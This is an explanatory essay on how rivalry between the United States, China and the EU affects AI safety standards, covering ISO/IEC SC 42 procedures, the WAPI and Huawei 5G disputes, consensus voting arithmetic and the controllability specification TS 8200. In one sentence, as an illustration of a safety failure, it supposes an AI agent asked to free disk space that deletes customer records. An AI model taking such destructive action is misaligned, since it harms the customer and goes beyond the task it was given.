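# How great-power rivalry shapes the safety content of international AI standards

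## How international AI standards are made and how rivalry could affect them

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out how to make, test or manage something, so that many organisations can do it in the same way. Standards for artificial intelligence (AI) cover, for example, how a company assesses an AI system's risks, checks its training data and tests the result. The United States, China and the European Union (EU) compete to lead in AI, and all three help to write these standards, some of which describe what a safe AI system is. The competition could bring safety standards out sooner, weaken their requirements, or leave each power with rules that are incompatible with the others'. It could also make little difference, since companies, unsettled science and slow procedures shape standards too.

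The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) define a standard as a document that a recognised body approves by consensus and that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. In this sense, an international standard is a voluntary technical document from a body such as ISO or IEC. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a study by Roberts and Ziosi that draws on interviews with 50 AI standards experts, uses this narrow meaning rather than a wider one that would include anything influential written by a business consortium or an open-source community.

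Most AI standards differ from more familiar standards in that companies can sell their products without them. Railway companies, by contrast, readily agree on a common track gauge because their trains couldn't cross borders without one. AI standards mostly address harm to other people and friction between the laws of different countries. As Roberts and Ziosi point out, companies usually need outside pressure, from regulators, customers or their own reputation, before they adopt such standards.

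### The bodies and the people in them

Three organisations are formally recognised as the world's main standards-makers: ISO, whose committees cover products as varied as soap and spacecraft; IEC, which deals with electrical technology; and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The ITU's AI work has mostly concerned AI used inside telecom networks. General AI standards come mainly from a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (SC 42).

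Americans lead SC 42 but do not control it. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) provides its secretariat, and Wael Diab, also from the United States, has chaired it from the start and will do so until the end of 2027. The subcommittee first met in Beijing in April 2018. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), it had 49 participating and 26 observing members by September 2025, about 15% more than a year earlier. It had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, 17 of them new that year.

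ISO's members are national standards bodies, one per country. Some are government agencies and others are private. Each body can join a committee as a participating member, which votes on drafts, or as an observer, which may comment but not vote. More than 800 experts take part in the AI committee, SC 42, through these bodies, and about 250 of them attend a typical plenary, half of them remotely.

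Most of these experts work for companies, partly because participating takes time and money. One of the people whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed contrasted well-paid industry specialists who put in 80 hours a week with civil society experts who struggle to find five. Another thought a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable with the procedures. Delegations from poorer countries are small and often abstain. Some large technology companies place experts in several national committees at once, which gives them influence over several countries' votes, though interviewees described OpenAI as largely absent. A "national position" in SC 42 may therefore reflect a multinational company's views as much as a government's, and a disagreement between countries there doesn't necessarily mean that their foreign ministries disagree.

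Each of the three powers also has its own system for developing standards. *Small yards, big tents* (Kerry 2024) describes the US system as led by industry and coordinated by ANSI, a private nonprofit. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, convenes and takes part in the discussions but does not direct them. NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025.

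The EU relies on two regional organisations, CEN for general standards and CENELEC for electrical ones, which have a joint AI committee called JTC 21. Under a 2012 regulation, the European Commission can ask such bodies for a "harmonised standard", which then overrides national standards across the EU. CEN and CENELEC often adopt ISO/IEC texts, sometimes with changes. The European and international committees also work together directly. ISO/IEC JTC 1 lists a planned joint ballot of JTC 21, SC 42 and an IEC subcommittee on a series of documents about the functional safety (safe operation) of systems that contain AI.

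In China, the Standardization Administration, a state agency, oversees national standards and represents the country in ISO and IEC. Two of its technical committees produce most of the AI standards. TC28 handles information technology and has an AI subcommittee. TC260 handles cybersecurity, takes guidance from the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, and produces most of the country's AI safety standards. *China's Approach to AI Standardisation* (Zhu, 2024) found that companies and research institutes had drafted all the national AI standards then in force, within limits set by the state, a pattern Zhu calls "enterprise-led and state-guided". The state's guidance shows in TC260's standard for generative AI services, which lists the violation of "core socialist values" first among the main risks, ahead of discrimination.

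### How a voluntary document gains force

ISO standards are voluntary. They gain force when someone with power over a company, above all a legislature, refers to them. The EU's AI Act leaves much of its technical detail to the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. Companies may prove compliance in other ways, but few will want the trouble. China also has a more direct route, because some of its national standards are mandatory from the day they take effect.

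Customers can do something similar by contract. A hospital or ministry buying an AI system can write a standard into the purchase terms, which the supplier must meet to win the sale. Certification makes this easier because an outside auditor checks compliance, so the buyer doesn't have to. Anthropic and Infosys are among the early users of ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's standard for how an organisation manages AI, but Roberts and Ziosi report that such uptake is the exception. In some industries, a few dominant buyers can force a whole supply chain to get certified. General-purpose AI has buyers in every sector, so no single buyer has much leverage, and models change so often that a certificate for a particular model could be out of date within months.

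Trade law also encourages governments to use international standards. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) are bound by its *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, which distinguishes voluntary standards from mandatory technical regulations. Article 2.4 requires a government writing a technical regulation to base it on the relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly complete. Under Article 2.5, if a regulation follows the international standard and serves a recognised aim such as national security, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade unless they can show otherwise. Article 5.4 extends the preference for international standards to testing and certification procedures. A country that gets its preferred wording into an ISO/IEC text therefore gains, in principle, some influence over the regulations of every other WTO member. This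 is a large part of why governments care about the committees that write these standards.

In principle, the agreement requires governments to base their rules on international standards, but its exceptions are wide. A government may set an international standard aside when it would be "ineffective or inappropriate" for a legitimate aim, and the agreement lists national security as one such aim. A government that comes to see AI chiefly as a security matter therefore has a readier excuse to write its own rules. The agreement also excludes purchasing specifications that governments write for their own needs, which fall under a separate treaty on procurement. It excludes services too, which may turn out to be the biggest gap for AI, since many customers never receive a product but send requests over the internet to a model on somebody else's computers. It is unclear how far the rules apply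 to a model sold that way.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

English distinguishes AI safety from AI security, and the difference affects what a standard requires. AI safety means preventing harm from an AI system, whether the cause is accident, misuse or the system's own behaviour. If a company asks an AI agent to free some disk space and the agent deletes the customer records, that is a safety failure, since nobody attacked the system. AI security means protecting AI systems from attackers, such as a thief who breaks into a developer's network and copies a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves). Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) illustrates the distinction with aviation, where engineers worry about safety and airport guards about security.

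Some cases could fall under either AI safety or AI security. A terrorist who gets a chatbot's help with a weapon is misusing the system, which makes this a safety problem under the definition above. In recent American usage, it would more likely be called a security problem, because AI security now includes protecting the nation from hostile uses of AI.

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security". Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explains that it can refer to the extreme risks that English speakers call AI safety, to the cybersecurity of models, or to "content security", which means keeping politically sensitive material out of a system's output. Some translators write "safety/security" when they cannot tell which is meant, but the context often helps. In July 2024, for example, the Chinese Communist Party's leadership called for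 a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan read this as a reference to large-scale threats to the public, because the sentence appeared in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety, and biosecurity, while the document discussed content created by generative AI elsewhere.

The meaning of *anquan* is harder to tell from a committee's name. In March 2026 TC260 set up Working Group 9 to develop AI *anquan* standards. SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026* (2026), from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, calls it the working group on "AI Security". Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026), from a consultancy that covers Chinese policy, calls it the "AI Safety Standards Working Group". Both translations are correct, but readers who see only "AI Security" might expect rules about hackers, while those who see only "AI Safety"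 might expect rules about dangerous model behaviour and conclude that Beijing and Western safety researchers want the same thing.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns against that conclusion. It cites a pledge on AI *anquan* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei and other Chinese companies signed in December 2024 as an example of "imagined convergence". The warning seems right, but it does not mean that the convergence is always imaginary. Sheehan documents real concern about extreme risks among senior Chinese scientists and some signs of it in official texts. Settling the matter either way depends on the standards' individual requirements rather than their titles.

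### Acceleration, dilution and fragmentation

Acceleration means that rivalry makes standards come sooner. To detect it, researchers can compare when a committee opened a project and when it published the standard with what a competitor had done shortly before. An ISO standard normally takes 18, 24 or 36 months, so an AI safety standard published in ten would need explaining. China had a documented motive for haste. Zhu cites a 2018 white paper from the China Electronics Standardization Institute, the state institute that runs the secretariats of TC28 and TC260. The paper described the early state of international AI standards as a chance for China to lead if it moved fast.

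It is hard to tell whether rivalry has sped up standards work, because the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 gave everyone a reason to hurry at the same time. Millions of people began to use a kind of system that existing standards hardly covered. Several of the 17 projects that SC 42 added in the year to September 2025 concern generative AI, and a committee without rivalry would probably have started most of them too. Better evidence that rivalry speeds up the work would be a standards body that changed its timetable after a rival's move and gave that move as its reason.

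Dilution means that standards require less than they would have without the rivalry. A sign of dilution is a requirement that appears in one draft but is removed from the next or kept only as an option. In ISO and IEC documents, the change can be as small as one word, because "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. A vague standard is evidence of dilution only if something stronger was proposed first.

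Even then, it is hard to know who weakened the text. Roberts and Ziosi found very little public information on who proposes and drafts standards, and companies that would have to pay to meet a requirement have an interest in weakening it, whatever their nationality. The science may also be too immature to support stricter requirements. There is no agreed measure of fairness for a large language model, for instance, and an ISO/IEC report on bias avoids the question by treating bias as a special case of inaccuracy. Roberts and Ziosi recommend that ISO and IEC stay with general procedures for well-understood problems and leave detailed tests of the newest models to quicker organisations. If they are right, many standards lack detail simply because careful committees need consensus and the evidence is incomplete.

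A standard can also be sped up and weakened at the same time. ISO and IEC have fast-track procedures, including one that lets an outside organisation submit a specification it has already written. These procedures save time, but the text gets less scrutiny and there is a greater risk that a company gets the wording it wants.

Standards are fragmented when they differ so much that meeting one does not help a company meet another. If one safety test satisfies both the Chinese and the European rule, the market is not fragmented, even if the rules are worded differently and require separate paperwork. The clearest evidence of fragmentation would be incompatible duties, such as one country requiring a company to keep certain records and another requiring it to delete them.

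Zhu argues that clashing national interests are already fragmenting AI standards, and suggested in 2024 that ISO and IEC may lose importance as a result. SC 42's membership has since grown, as the figures above show. That counts against the idea that countries are leaving, but it is little evidence of whether members agree with each other or what standards they later write at home.

Incompatible rules can arise even between friendly countries. American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a hiring process may be discriminatory if it selects one protected group at less than 80% of the rate of the most favoured group. One expert whom Roberts and Ziosi interviewed noted that a standard which followed this rule would be illegal to deploy in Britain, because British equality law differs. Great-power rivalry did not cause that conflict. It also did not obviously cause the European finding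 that some ISO/IEC standards were inadequate for the AI Act, or the volume of overlapping guidance from industry consortia and government institutes that several interviewees found overwhelming.

Great-power rivalry, industry pressure, immature science and slow committees can all produce the same patterns, so a single case seldom shows which one caused them, but comparing cases can help. Industry pressure should weaken texts wherever the same companies sit on committees. Immature science should leave gaps at about the same points in everyone's standards. A slow committee will also be slow with uncontroversial projects. Rivalry is the more likely cause when the delay, missing requirement or incompatible duty appears only on subjects the powers dispute, and countries divide on it along the lines of that dispute.

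## Earlier disputes over Wi-Fi encryption and 5G standards

Two telecom disputes between the United States and China are useful for comparison because they are largely over. In 2003 China tried to impose its own Wi-Fi encryption. In 2019 the United States restricted dealings with Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker that was helping to write the 5G standard for mobile networks. According to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024), today's worry that a country might capture a standards body began with the arguments over 5G and then spread to AI.

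### WAPI

Wi-Fi equipment follows the 802.11 family of standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association incorporated in New York. In May 2003 China issued two national standards that required all wireless network equipment sold in the country to use a different security method, WAPI (WLAN Authentication and Privacy Infrastructure). Its developers, a Chinese industry group, said that Wi-Fi's encryption was flawed. Researchers had indeed broken the original Wi-Fi encryption in 2001, and IEEE did not approve a full replacement, 802.11i, until 2004.

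American companies objected mainly to the terms of access. According to a timeline from ANSI, China set a deadline of December 2003, moved it to June 2004, and then published a list of Chinese companies that foreign manufacturers had to take as production partners. The list had about two dozen companies. The *Consortium Standards Bulletin*, a law firm's newsletter on standards, explains that foreign manufacturers had no guarantee of finding a partner, and that chipmakers feared having to share their most valuable designs with one. Intel, Texas Instruments and Broadcom announced they would stop selling the affected products in China after 31 May.

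Cromer, in *China's WAPI Policy* (2005), points out that the Chinese government could have licensed WAPI directly to any equipment maker on equal terms. That would have met the security aim just as well, so the partner list is the best evidence that Beijing also wanted to help Chinese companies.

The dispute became political in March 2004, when the US secretaries of state and commerce and the US trade representative wrote jointly to two Chinese vice-premiers. The US officials called the mandate a dangerous precedent for using standards as a trade barrier, according to IT World Canada's *US gov't voices opposition to China's WLAN standard*. At a trade meeting in April, China agreed to suspend the mandate indefinitely, revise WAPI based on comments from Chinese and foreign firms, and take the subject to international standards bodies. The US trade representative's office listed the deal under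 "industrial policies" (USTR, 2004). Trade pressure stopped the mandate before any international body had judged WAPI's technical merits.

Cromer thought the United States would also have had a good case under the WTO's rules on international standards. The Americans would have had to show that Wi-Fi was secure enough for China's stated aim. China could not have defended itself by arguing that it had never accepted Wi-Fi, because WTO judges had already ruled, in a dispute over sardines, that an international standard doesn't need everyone's consent. The same rules made ISO/IEC approval valuable to China, because a future WAPI mandate would be much easier to defend if WAPI were an international standard too.

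In October 2005, China submitted a revised WAPI for a fast-track ISO/IEC ballot alongside 802.11i. Voting closed on 7 March 2006. IT World Canada reported that 8 national standards bodies voted for WAPI and 17 against, while 24 voted for 802.11i and 3 against.

Some objections were technical. InformationWeek reported that several national bodies complained about WAPI's undisclosed security algorithms, which outsiders could not examine for weaknesses. WAPI also appeared incompatible with 802.11i and earlier Wi-Fi equipment. IEEE's working group said that WAPI's supporters had refused to supply working devices to non-Chinese companies, which made independent testing difficult. Other objections were procedural, mainly that a closed group had developed WAPI.

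Commercial and political interests also influenced the ballot. 802.11i was already well established in the market, and some voters complained of intense lobbying. The Chinese group behind WAPI accused its opponents of spreading false information and breaking ISO's rules, according to *China strongly against 802.11i for spreading misinformation* (2006), published by CERNET, China's academic computer network. New Zealand's standards body supported 802.11i but thought that parts of WAPI might be valuable additions later, which suggests that not everyone who voted for 802.11i rejected WAPI's technology.

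China soon removed one of the technical objections, the secrecy of WAPI's cipher, SMS4. Eight days after voting closed, Johnston (2006) told a cryptography mailing list that the cipher had appeared in print in Chinese. More than two years later, the China National Body was still asking for a stand-alone international standard in *The Validity of WAPI IS Option* (2008). Secrecy was thus not the only obstacle, though the later resistance could reflect either incompatibility or the commercial weight of existing Wi-Fi products.

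WAPI survived in China. The government said it would continue to support the standard, and 22 companies, including Lenovo, Huawei and the country's large telecom operators, formed an association to promote it. Observers at the time expected it to remain a niche product for government offices. In 2011 China brought two more security proposals to ISO/IEC, and slides from IEEE (2011) advised its engineers to answer only the technical arguments and leave the political and legal ones to others. A decade later, China's national body was still raising security objections, this time to the 2020 edition of 802.11 when ISO/IEC balloted it. That edition also contained a feature designed for Chinese radio frequencies, according to the list of amendments in IEEE's *8802-2020 FDIS Ballot comments and responses* (2022).

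WAPI was an attempt at fragmentation that mostly failed. Commercial interests could explain most of the dispute without state rivalry, since Chinese firms stood to gain from controlling access and American chipmakers risked losing sales and designs. There is little sign of acceleration. IEEE approved 802.11i a year after China issued WAPI, but the old encryption's known weakness was reason enough to replace it.

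### Huawei and the 5G standard

On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. The list names organisations that BIS considers a risk to American security or foreign policy, and people and companies need a licence to send them most items covered by US export rules. The rules also cover technology shared in speech, so an engineer who described an unpublished American design in a closed meeting with Huawei staff could be exporting it.

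US government guidance changed quickly in 2019. A temporary licence in May allowed American companies to work with Huawei where 5G standards required it. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped that clause in August, reasoning that existing rules already allowed enough because they do not control information freely available to the public. *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) then listed activities that still needed a licence if they involved both Huawei and controlled technology. These included closed working groups, emails with technical attachments, and draft position papers not intended for publication.

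Engineers could not easily tell which meetings were legally safe, because standards bodies differ in how much of their work is public and participants' employers were not always known. A violation could bring a heavy fine or prison, so many companies chose to keep quiet. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2024) later acknowledged that American firms had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that those bodies had come to see the United States as a less attractive place to meet. One organisation told BIS that its lawyers would probably keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend.

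On 22 May, within a week of Huawei's listing, IEEE barred the company's employees from reviewing unpublished papers and from closed technical discussions (IEEE, 2019). Chinese scientists protested (SCMP, 2019), and the US government clarified that the controls did not apply to IEEE's publishing. On 2 June IEEE let Huawei employees review papers again. Huawei's engineers could still attend IEEE standards meetings, which the IEEE Standards Association treated as public sessions.

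The Commerce Department then wrote an exemption for standards work and widened it twice:

| Rule | Whose presence it covered | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Huawei and its listed affiliates | Sharing low-level technology in a recognised standards organisation |
| September 2022 | Organisations under the Entity List's main provision | The same, plus low-level software and some cryptography, for any standard meant for publication |
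| July 2024 | Also organisations under other restrictions, such as those on military users | The same items, plus work on mandatory standards and on standards already published |

The 2020 rule proved too narrow because Huawei was not the only listed company taking part in standards work. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization of Certain "Items" to Entities on the Entity List* (2022) explains that companies still didn't know whether other listed organisations were taking part. The 2022 rule in turn left out more than 400 organisations that the bureau had listed under other provisions.

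The 2024 rule exempts information from the export regulations if it meets two conditions. First, it must be technology or software that is not on the Commerce Control List, is on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, or belongs to certain categories of cryptography. Second, its release must serve a standard that is already public or that its developers intend to publish. The exemption also covers testing whether products conform to a standard, but not more sensitive technology or commercial discussions on the sidelines of standards meetings.

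Despite these disputes, the industry kept a single global 5G standard. It comes from 3GPP, a partnership of regional telecom standards organisations in which Huawei and its American competitors continued to work together. Later versions of the standard did not split either, and they are a better test because 3GPP had finished the first full version in 2018, before the listing.

The Huawei case therefore shows that American participation fell but the standard did not fragment. The evidence for the fall is mostly testimony from companies and associations that wanted looser controls, and BIS gives no count of missed meetings or withheld proposals. BIS's admission is still credible because it in effect criticizes the bureau's own earlier rules. Export controls probably do not fully explain weaker American engagement in standards generally. The United States Studies Centre, using more than two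 decades of data, found that American engagement and leadership in ISO and IEC had levelled off or declined while China's grew.

### How far the comparison with AI safety holds

Rivals have a strong reason to agree on radio standards, because a phone is much less useful if it can't connect to foreign networks. Two incompatible versions of 5G would have raised costs for phone makers and network operators on both sides. Patents also encourage agreement, because a company whose invention becomes an essential part of the standard can collect royalties on every device that uses it. The company therefore wants the standard to cover as many countries as possible, and it wants its engineers in the meetings where members choose between inventions.

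Financial interests can also divide rivals when one country's firms control access to the technology, as happened with WAPI. But the incentives to agree on a common text were unusually strong in 5G, and they are mostly absent for AI safety standards. Companies can sell AI products without a shared standard, so if standards split, a developer would need to run a second set of tests, but its product would still work. Few safety procedures earn royalties, and most only add costs. Kerry contrasts the design of a mobile chip, a purely technical question, with AI standards, which also involve broader social considerations. Engineers can measure whether two chips communicate, but they can't determine by measurement how much risk a society should accept.

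Some AI standards resemble radio standards in needing a common format. A digital label that marks a picture as AI-generated is of little use if software in other countries can't read it. Most requirements for risk assessment or testing don't need a common format, so the survival of a single 5G standard is weak grounds for expecting a single AI safety standard.

Civil aviation is a more encouraging comparison, and BIS used it to justify the 2024 exemption. American and Russian regulators both take part in the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets worldwide air safety standards, even though US export controls apply to some of its members. Airlines need common rules to fly between countries, and an unsafe foreign aircraft can endanger anyone below it. A dangerous AI model could also cause harm across borders, which gives governments a reason to cooperate, but AI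 companies don't need common rules for their daily business as airlines do.

Uncertainty about export controls kept American engineers quiet even where the law might have allowed them to speak, and the same could happen in an AI committee that includes a listed Chinese company. The current exemption isn't limited to telecom, so it should cover most ordinary work on published AI standards, but it may not cover the most sensitive parts of frontier safety. A detailed test of whether a model can help build a weapon might contain technology that the United States controls for security reasons, and developers might not want to publish it anyway.

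Excluding rivals can also deprive standards writers of information about security flaws. One organisation warned BIS that large companies on its Entity List, if shut out, might keep the flaws they discover to themselves while developing competing standards. AI developers face a similar problem, since an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's.

The clearest lesson from WAPI is that a national mandate can divide a market even if the standard loses the international vote. The 8–17 defeat did not stop China from using WAPI at home, and the earlier trade deal had already lifted the obligation on foreign companies. American chipmakers had leverage in 2004 because they could threaten to withhold products that Chinese manufacturers needed. American developers of AI models have less leverage because the leading ones don't offer their models in China.

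The objection to WAPI's secret cipher is harder to apply to AI safety tests. Cryptographers expect a good cipher to remain secure when everyone knows how it works, so secrecy counts against it. But an AI safety test can become useless once developers have seen the questions and trained their models on them. A government could have a sound reason to keep a test secret, and foreign companies would still have no way to check that it was fair.

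## Consensus voting on AI safety text in ISO and IEC

WAPI was submitted to ISO and IEC as a finished text and put on a fast track, so the national bodies mostly had to accept or reject it. Most AI documents take a slower route that lets members rewrite a draft several times before they vote. If rivalry weakens a safety standard, it probably does so during those rewrites.

### From proposal to publication

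ISO/IEC (2026) set out the procedure in the 21st edition of their *Directives, Part 1*, the first to apply a single set of rules to both organisations. A document starts with a proposal from a national body, another committee or certain outside organisations. The proposer supplies at least an outline and nominates a project leader. The committee then votes, normally over 12 weeks. In a committee as large as SC 42, the project goes ahead if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least five of them promise experts, so neither the United States nor China can start a project alone.

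Experts in a working group write the first drafts, and the project leader must set aside any national position while managing the work. The group's draft then normally goes to the whole committee for at least eight weeks of comments. This is the main opportunity for national bodies to change the content, and the committee has to answer every comment.

The draft moves to the next stage when the committee's chair judges that the participating members have reached consensus. ISO and IEC define consensus as "general agreement, characterized by the absence of sustained opposition to substantial issues", and the process must try to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments. Consensus doesn't require unanimity. Opposition counts as sustained only if an important group with a stake in the matter maintains it at minuted meetings, and even then it isn't a veto. The committee's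 leaders must try in good faith to resolve the objection, but if they fail, they can record it and continue, and the opponents can appeal.

Under these rules, the leadership decides case by case which interests are important, so an objection from a large country or company may carry more weight at this stage than a single vote would. In SC 42, the chair who makes this decision is American. Any two participating members who disagree with a plan to move a draft forward can force a discussion at a meeting, which gives some protection against a partisan chair.

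The enquiry stage comes next, and every national body has 12 weeks to vote. A body can't make a yes vote conditional on changes. If it finds the draft unacceptable, it has to vote no and give technical reasons. A draft that passes and needs no technical changes goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee puts a revised text to another vote, usually a six-week vote on a final draft, after which nobody can make technical changes.

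Since the 2026 edition of their rules, ISO and IEC automatically cancel a project that has not reached the final-draft stage after 36 months, though a committee can get one extension of up to a year, according to a guide from the Japanese standards bodies (JISC/JSA, 2026).

### How the votes add up

For an enquiry draft or final draft to pass, at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members must be in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast may be against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments don't count.

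Suppose SC 42's 49 participating members vote on a draft, with 29 in favour, 11 against and nine abstaining. Of the 40 votes that count, 72.5% are in favour, which is more than two-thirds. The draft still fails because more than a quarter (27.5%) are against. If one opponent changed sides, the result would be 30–10 and the draft would pass with exactly a quarter against.

If all nine abstainers had voted yes, the draft would have passed 38–11, with only 22.4% against. ISO and IEC encourage national bodies to abstain when they have no national consensus or no expert on the subject, and small delegations often do. Abstentions therefore give a determined minority more power than its share of the membership suggests.

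If only participating members vote, the quarter rule is the stricter test, since a draft with at most 25% against has at least 75% in favour. The two-thirds rule matters when other national bodies also vote, because it prevents them from carrying a draft that too few participating members support. If participating members vote 20–12 in favour and another 20 countries all vote yes, only 23% of the total is against, but the draft fails because just 62.5% of participating members support it.

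ISO and IEC also publish three kinds of document that are easier to approve than a full international standard. The last column below applies if all 49 participating members vote and nobody else does.

| Document | Can it contain requirements? | Approval | "No" votes needed to block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | 13 |
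| Technical Specification (TS) | Yes | Two-thirds of participating members' votes | 17 |
| Publicly Available Specification | Yes | Simple majority of participating members' votes | 25 |
| Technical Report (TR) | No | Simple majority of participating members' votes | 25 |

The 29–11 vote that defeats an international standard would thus be enough to approve the same text as a technical specification. Committees can make this switch at several points. If members can't settle the technical issues in time, they can publish a specification while they keep working towards a standard. After a failed enquiry vote, the chair can send the text out again as a draft specification. After a failed final vote, the committee can publish the text as a specification or cancel it.

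A draft standard that is published as a technical specification instead can keep all of its requirements, so it mainly loses status. A draft that becomes a technical report loses much more, since a report can't contain requirements, recommendations or permissions. Specifications also make it easier for rivals to pursue different approaches inside the same organisation, because ISO and IEC allow competing specifications with different technical solutions, provided that none conflicts with an existing international standard.

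### The lowest-common-denominator argument

The worry about dilution is that consensus voting between rivals reduces safety text to whatever the least demanding country will accept. The argument has four steps:

1. Rivalry gives some countries a reason to oppose a strict safety requirement that they would otherwise accept, perhaps because a rival wrote it or because it would burden their own companies.
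2. Those countries can block the document or delay it badly.
3. The requirement's supporters would rather have a weak document than none, so they give way.
4. The published text therefore contains only what the least demanding countries accept.

Opponents can delay a document more easily than they can defeat it. SC 42 gives each country one vote, so the United States or China would need a dozen allies to defeat a standard if every member voted. The EU's members vote separately, which gives Europe more potential weight than either country. The 36-month limit makes delay more useful, because supporters of a contested requirement may have to choose between dropping it and losing the project.

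Instead of giving way, supporters can keep the requirement and accept a specification rather than a standard, or take the text to another organisation. Whether they do depends on why they wanted the document. A government that plans to cite it in law may care a lot about its status, while a company that wants a common test may not.

The conclusion about the least demanding countries is too strong, because no single country has a veto. If the 49 members are lined up from the most lenient to the strictest, and each votes against any text stricter than it likes, a standard can be as strict as the thirteenth country will accept, because the 12 before it aren't enough to block it. For a specification the decisive country is the seventeenth, and for a report it is the twenty-fifth. In this simple model, which ignores countries that vote no because a text is too weak, the more lenient members have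 more influence over a standard, but the most lenient one doesn't control it. The model also implies that the strictest content can pass most easily in a report, which can't oblige anybody to do anything.

The claim about rivalry is the hardest to check because companies object to expensive requirements whoever proposes them. The United States Studies Centre found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC, but that its rise mostly reflected its economic growth and innovation, and that it had not yet captured either organisation in any apparent way. However, this evidence is about participation, and a country can get a sentence removed without capturing a committee.

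### A Chinese-led document on controlling AI

ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a good document to check for diluted safety content because controlling AI systems is a central concern of AI safety, and Chinese experts led the work under an American chair.

The specification sets out a framework for observing what an AI system is doing, changing its state, and transferring control between the system and an outside controller. If a self-driving car meets roadworks it can't handle, for example, the driver has to notice, take over in time and know what the car was about to do. TS 8200 includes general requirements for controllability and separate ones for systems that keep learning while in use. It also defines levels of controllability and covers the cost of a handover, uncertainty during it, and ways to check that control works. The controller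 can be a human or "another external agent", so a system can be controllable in this sense without direct human control.

SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025) includes TS 8200 among six published ISO/IEC documents whose development Chinese experts led. SESEC's *Brief introduction to the Basic Standards Working Group* also lists TS 8200 in the work programme of a Chinese group led by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, with deputy leaders from Tsinghua University and the telecom company ZTE. China's standards body probably submitted the original proposal, because a proposer nominates the project leader. However, BSI's *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a page on which Britain's national standards body invited comments on the proposal, doesn't name the proposer.

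The proposal for TS 8200 asked for a specification from the start, so the choice of document doesn't show that members failed to agree on a full standard. ISO and IEC use specifications when a subject is still developing, as ways of controlling AI systems clearly were. AI Standards Hub's entry for the specification (2024) dates the project's first stage to August 2021 and publication to April 2024. That is about 32 months, an ordinary timetable that gives no sign that rivalry hurried the work.

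The wording did change between the proposal's statement of purpose and the published introduction:

| Subject | Proposal | Published introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Where control can change hands | Designers "should" consider the exact points | They "can" consider them |
| How a handover works | It "should be easily executable" | "Ideally" it stays within reasonable limits |
| Testing | The effectiveness of control transfer "needs to be tested" | The effectiveness of control "can be tested" |
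| Aim of control | Systems stay "within functional safety limits" | The phrase is gone |
| Whose safety | "end-users" | "users and other persons" |

Four of these changes soften the text and one broadens it. The softer wording already appeared in ISO/IEC's late-2023 draft of the same title, so members agreed on it before publication. The reference to the safety of "other persons" was still incomplete in that draft. The tracked changes in the draft's introduction are mostly editorial.

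The softer wording is weak evidence of dilution. A proposal has to persuade a committee to start a project, whereas an introduction describes a finished document, and the requirements are in a different part of TS 8200. Nothing in the proposal, the late-2023 introduction or the published one shows which country or company wanted the softer wording, or why. The document's wide scope may be enough to explain it. TS 8200 applies to every kind of organisation, from companies to charities, and a reasonable handover time for a car would make no sense for a system that screens loan applications.

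TS 8200 does not show that a rival government had safety text cut. Showing that would require ballot results, national comments or accounts from people who attended the meetings, all of which are hard to get. Hennessy and Mügge, in *European standardization in flux* (2026), report that most of the people they interviewed about AI standard-setting in Europe would talk freely only off the record. The United States Studies Centre has urged standards organisations to publish votes, proposals and, where possible, how much each participant contributed.

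### Functional safety

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as a sensor that stops a factory press when a hand comes near. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers functional safety in AI systems. Roberts and Ziosi count it among the standards aimed directly at preventing harm, but it is a technical report, so companies cannot comply with or violate it.

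The committee may have chosen a technical report for such an important subject because it wanted to collect the state of the art before trying to write requirements, rather than because a negotiation failed. ISO and IEC list this as a normal use of a technical report. It would have been sensible here, since engineers find it much harder to predict the behavior of a neural network than that of a simple safety switch.

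Work on functional safety has continued with a series that is due for a joint ballot with the European committee. If the series contains requirements, functional safety will have moved from a report to a stronger type of document, the opposite of what the dilution argument implies. The European committee's involvement also suggests that at least some of the powers would rather share a text on this subject than write their own.

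SC 42 is already upgrading another of the six Chinese-led documents, ISO/IEC TS 4213, a 2022 specification for measuring how well AI systems classify things. SESEC's list of unpublished projects shows its broader replacement without the "TS" label, which means the committee is preparing it as a full international standard. A document with weak status can evidently lead to a full standard, although a classification test is much less politically sensitive than a limit on dangerous models.

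### In defence of modest standards

Many safety standards are general on purpose. ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management describe processes for organisations of every kind, so the lack of a numerical risk limit doesn't show that somebody removed one.

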